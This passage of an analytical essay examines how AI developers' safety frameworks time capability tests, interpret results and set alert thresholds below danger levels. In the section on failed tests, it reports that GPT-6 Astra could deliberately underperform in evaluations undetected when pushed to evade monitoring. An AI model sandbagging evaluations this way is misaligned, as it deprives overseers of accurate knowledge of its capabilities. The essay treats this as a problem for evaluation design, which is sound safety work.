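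The research threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles. Under the July revision, a doubled pace counts only if the trend also looks likely to accelerate further, so AI tools that merely offset a slowdown elsewhere wouldn't be enough. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's interval for October runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, which is too wide to show whether the pace had doubled.

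Anthropic has loosened the link between test results and action. Its 2023 policy required tests every three months and a sixfold scaling buffer between current models and the next threshold. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It also dropped the fixed buffer, because nobody could say how large it should be. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how earlier versions of the policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

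In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

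OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each hazard it tracks. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. According to The Decoder, models at the High level require safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level require them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version didn't yet specify the responses to a model at the Critical level.

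In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, and it tightened security without waiting for proof. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised a revised framework that would cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release.

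Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a formal alert system. For each "critical capability level", the company sets alert thresholds meant to show that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level, the company can test more often or move the threshold. Version 3.1, published in April, added lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for models that might evade oversight, so that some safeguards start before the potential harm is severe.

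Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it uses general benchmark scores and facts such as the model's size to decide whether another assessment is needed, and it may run quick versions of the hazard tests. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic gives a numerical alert level in its framework.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier that their models haven't reached. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They must also allow a safety margin for later improvements, weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, but each company decides how large the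 margin is. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. They generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

### Compute, a general index or a test for each hazard

The easiest testing trigger to apply is the amount of computing power used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. A developer knows this number before training starts, and it is hard to manipulate.

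Compute is a poor guide to particular abilities, however, because it doesn't reflect what a developer trained the model to do or how well. Anthropic's policy gives, as an example of normal progress, a year in which compute triples and better methods triple what each unit of compute achieves. If methods kept improving at that rate, a model trained two years from now with 10²⁵ operations would be equivalent to one trained today with nine times as many. A fixed compute limit is therefore best used to decide which developers have to test at all.

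*Effective compute*, which counts better methods as well as extra hardware, partly solves this problem. A test triggered by growth in effective compute comes sooner when progress speeds up, unlike one set for a fixed date. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase. In the company's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so the next assessment would be due after about 7.6 months. If the pace doubled, it would be due after about 3.8 months.

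A general index has the same advantage and also measures what the model can do. It requires little extra testing, since developers run most of the benchmarks anyway. But it can miss a jump in one specialised capability. If an index is a plain average of 40 tests, a gain of 40 percentage points on one of them raises it by only one point. A developer who waited for the general score to reach a retesting threshold could have tested Mythos Preview's cyber ability too late.

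Separate tests for each hazard would catch such a jump if a suitable test exists. These tests are slow to build and go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range, and the best models had saturated it by the day of its first results. Testing for many hazards also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

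Morris and colleagues propose tracking both the general capability floor and the spikes above it. They observe that developers' frameworks now concentrate on the spikes. The case for tracking both is strong, but the proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that it gives earlier warnings than hazard tests alone.

The jaggedness index would be a bad trigger by itself. It fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro because the weaker skill caught up. In a dangerous project, a weak skill catching up may remove the bottleneck, and a developer who watched only for rising jaggedness would miss it. It's better to watch the general index and each field's score separately.

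A developer could use both the general index and the scores for individual fields to decide when to test. It would test for every hazard whenever the general index had risen by about as much as it normally does in three months. If one field's score exceeded the level predicted from the general index by more than ordinary scatter would explain, the developer would immediately retest for the hazards that depend on that field. Noise will sometimes set off this second trigger, so the developer should do a quick retest before anything more expensive.

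### What a failed or passed test establishes

A model's failure on a test of one component skill rules out a hazard only if three conditions hold. First, the hazard must require that skill. A model's failure to avoid detection, for instance, gives little reassurance about attacks on networks that nobody monitors. Second, the testers must have brought out the model's full ability. Third, the attacker must have no other way to supply the skill, such as a colleague, ordinary software or another model.

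The second condition greatly affects the result. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that models without it never pass the test. If good testers would detect the skill 80% of the time and the model fails, the chance that it has the skill falls to about 8%. If poor testers would detect it only 30% of the time, the chance after a failure is still 23%.

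A model may also fail a test because it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This is evidence of what the model can do under pressure, but it doesn't show that the model underperforms deliberately in ordinary tests. Still, a failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when testers have also looked for signs of deliberate underperformance.

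Test results increasingly leave developers unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore already decided to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. This is a sensible response when a test can't rule out a capability, because the precaution doesn't depend on an uncertain judgement.

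Passing a test shows that a model is hazardous only if an attacker could also complete the remaining stages of an attack. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, was not enough to show that it could attack well-defended systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further evidence from expert-led assessments, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and produced working exploits for them.

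OpenAI concluded that the model was at the Critical level. Under its definition, a model must either develop such exploits for many hardened systems without human help or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish. The first condition describes a component task, so a model can meet it without being able to finish an attack on a network with an active security team. A threshold at that level is still reasonable if exploit development is the bottleneck for many attackers, because they may be able to do the rest themselves.

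| Result of a component test | Other evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Skill is necessary, elicitation was thorough, and the attacker can't get the skill elsewhere | The hazard is ruled out for this model and this kind of attacker |
| Failed | Any of the three is doubtful | The hazard remains possible |
| Passed | The attacker can complete every other stage | The hazard is ruled in |
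| Passed | Another necessary stage is out of reach | That stage is now the bottleneck and needs testing most |

The first conclusion needs checking again when the model gets better tools, as well as when its successor appears.

### How far below the danger level to set the alert

Suppose models become dangerous when their time horizon on some kind of task reaches a certain length, the danger level. The horizon doubles at a steady rate, developers test at fixed intervals, and safeguards take a known time to build. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold in one test. Nobody notices that models have passed the threshold until the next test, and the safeguards are ready only after the response time that follows. During that whole period, the horizon grows by a factor of

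2^((testing interval + response time) / doubling time)

For the safeguards to be ready by the time models reach the danger level, the alert has to be lower by the same factor:

alert level = danger level × 2^(−(testing interval + response time) / doubling time)

With three months for each and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the exponent is −6/4.7, or about −1.28, which puts the alert at 41% of the danger level. If the danger level were 40 hours, the alert would be at 16.5 hours. A longer doubling time of 8 months would put it at 59%, or almost 24 hours.

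The developer may also want to allow for a sudden jump. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, and adding seven months to the sum lowers the alert threshold to 15% of the danger level.

| Testing interval | Response time | Jump ahead of trend | Alert, doubling in 4.7 months | Alert, doubling in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | none | 41% | 59% |
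| 3 months | 3 months | 7 months | 15% | 32% |
| 6 months | 3 months | none | 27% | 46% |
| 1 month | 3 months | none | 55% | 71% |
| 3 months | none (safeguards ready) | none | 64% | 77% |

Preparing safeguards in advance helps more here than testing monthly, because it removes all three months of response time, while monthly tests save only two months. Response time depends on how much preparation a developer has already done. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical ability, but it already had safeguards for High-level models and had been hardening its research systems after an earlier security incident.

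These percentages are illustrative and apply to time horizons. They can't be applied directly to ordinary test scores, since 41% of a score of 80% has no particular meaning. On METR's average curve, a model whose horizon is 41% of the danger level succeeds at about 32% of tasks of the dangerous length, compared with 50% for a model at the danger level. A model at 15% of the danger level succeeds at about 16% of them. A tester could use those success rates as alert thresholds if the hazard's tasks follow a similar curve.

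The formula also assumes the doubling time is known. If progress turned out 1.4 times as fast as the 4.7-month trend, which is roughly the typical error in recent benchmark forecasts, the alert should have been set at 29% instead of 41%. When two trends are plausible, it is safer to base the alert on the faster one, even if a central forecast would give weight to both.

In principle, a developer that tests every model before release, and delays release for as long as necessary, would not need a margin to prevent public misuse. The margin would then mainly help it avoid delays. But a model can also cause harm during internal use, be stolen before release, or become more capable after release as tools improve. Competition may also make a company unwilling to wait.

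### When the test is late or too weak

A test can also miss the moment when a model passes the alert. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how this could happen when money for testing is short. The simulation projects METR's seven-month doubling trend from 2025 to 2030 and generates a test every three months. It assumes that a task that takes people twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full test includes tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When the budget is too small, the testers drop the hardest tasks first.

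Bova then compares two ways of detecting when models reach a horizon of about two weeks. One fits METR's logistic curve to the results. The other adds up pass rates, giving more weight to harder tasks, and resembles the usual practice of setting a threshold as a benchmark score. The logistic method detected the crossing at about the right time even on a small budget. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late, and often not at all during the simulated period.

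A model can't earn points on tasks the testers have removed, but the logistic method can still estimate its horizon from the remaining tasks, as long as the model fails some of them. With METR's average slope and Bova's cost assumption, a tenth of the full budget still pays for tasks up to about 1.3 times as long as the model's horizon, so the results still cover the point where success falls to 50%.

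The simulation favours the logistic method, because the simulated models follow a logistic curve exactly. Real models don't, and METR's estimates for recent models shifted by several hours when a few short tasks changed. The safest conclusion is that testers shouldn't use a raw pass rate as an alert if they have dropped the hardest tasks. They should keep some tasks that current models fail, even if they can make only a few attempts at each.

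Bova leaves weak elicitation to future work, but a forecaster can add a rough allowance for it. If a determined user could reach twice the horizon that the testers measured, the elicitation gap is 2, and the alert has to be half as high:

alert level = danger level × 2^(−(interval + response + jump + detection lag) / doubling time) / elicitation gap

The alert is at 15% of the danger level when the doubling time is 4.7 months, the testing interval and response time are three months each, the detection lag is two months, the gap is 2 and there is no jump. A gap of 2 has the same effect as one extra doubling time of delay. Testers can estimate the gap by giving a second team more time and a larger token budget, then comparing the two teams' results.

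Even careful developers make basic mistakes in elicitation. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had run some tests without asking the model to reason step by step, or without taking the best of several answers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an undated count, found that nine companies' policies set out how often to test and seven addressed elicitation.

The allowance can be smaller for AI research. Google DeepMind points out that outsiders may work much harder than its testers to get help with an attack, but probably won't put more effort than the company itself into using its models for AI research. The company can therefore use recorded speedups in its own research as evidence, but these show an acceleration only after it has begun.

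### Whether wide margins cause too many false alarms

Adding every allowance can make the alert threshold very low. With a seven-month jump, a two-month detection lag and an elicitation gap of 2, it falls to about 5% of the danger level. If the danger level is 40 hours, the threshold is just over two hours, which GPT-5 had already reached on METR's software tasks in 2025. Critics could reasonably object that such an alert would sound constantly and that people would learn to ignore it.

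The worst cases are unlikely to coincide. A forecaster can draw each allowance at random from a plausible range, repeat the calculation thousands of times, and choose the highest alert threshold at which safeguards are late in no more than, say, 5% of runs. This threshold will usually be well above the one found by adding up the worst cases.

Many apparent false alarms are also just early ones. With the alert at 41%, safeguards are ready up to three months before models become dangerous. With the alert at 15% and no jump, they are ready seven to ten months before. The lower alert therefore puts safeguards in place seven months further ahead of need if progress stays on trend. If progress stalls, the extra period could be much longer.

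OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the burden of safeguards. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. At that rate, seven unnecessary months of monitoring would use as much compute as about six weeks of the monitored work. OpenAI also warned that the checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including cyber defence.

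Early safeguards are worthwhile if

p × s × M > F

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the share of the harm that the safeguards would prevent, M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of the safeguards. If a miss would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards, and they would prevent half the harm, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. A test result that leaves a 23% chance would easily justify it. If a miss would cost only three times as much, the same safeguards would not be worthwhile until the chance was above 67%.

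Competition lowers s when a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because attackers can use that model instead. Google DeepMind considers this in its decisions. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify weak safeguards by pointing to the others. Anthropic's policy addresses this problem by requiring approval from its board and an independent trust for any risk report that relies heavily on this argument. The report must also explain what the company has done to encourage regulation.

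Staged responses reduce the cost of false alarms by matching the expense of each step to the strength of the evidence:

- At the lowest alert, which allows for a jump, the developer tests monthly, improves elicitation and designs the safeguards. These steps are cheap and shorten the later response.
- At the higher alert, without the allowance for a jump, it builds the safeguards, tests them against simulated attackers and limits access to the riskiest abilities.
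- When it can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, it turns on the full safeguards and holds back any model that lacks them.

If a model jumps straight past the first two stages, the developer has to delay the release until it finishes the safeguards. The delay may cost less than running the safeguards for seven extra months in case of a jump. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards later, so it should keep the allowance for a jump at every stage.

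Anthropic used a milder form of staging in 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically apply the stricter standard. Google DeepMind's tracked levels similarly allow a lighter response before a model reaches the critical level.

If an alert keeps going off and no danger is found, its threshold needs correcting. Google DeepMind allows itself to reset an alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable when new evidence shows that the test was easier than it looked. It becomes dangerous if a company raises the threshold every time a model reaches it, because the margin between the alert and the critical level then shrinks without anyone deciding that it should. The developer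 should record the reason for each reset and keep the critical level fixed unless there is new evidence about the harm.

Retesting only the field whose score jumps also helps keep alarms useful. In spring 2026, a jump in exploit development scores was a reason to retest whole cyberattacks immediately, but not to assume that models could now guide laboratory work. A developer that limits its response to the affected field can set a lower alert threshold there and leave the others unchanged. If the general index also jumps, every hazard needs a new test.
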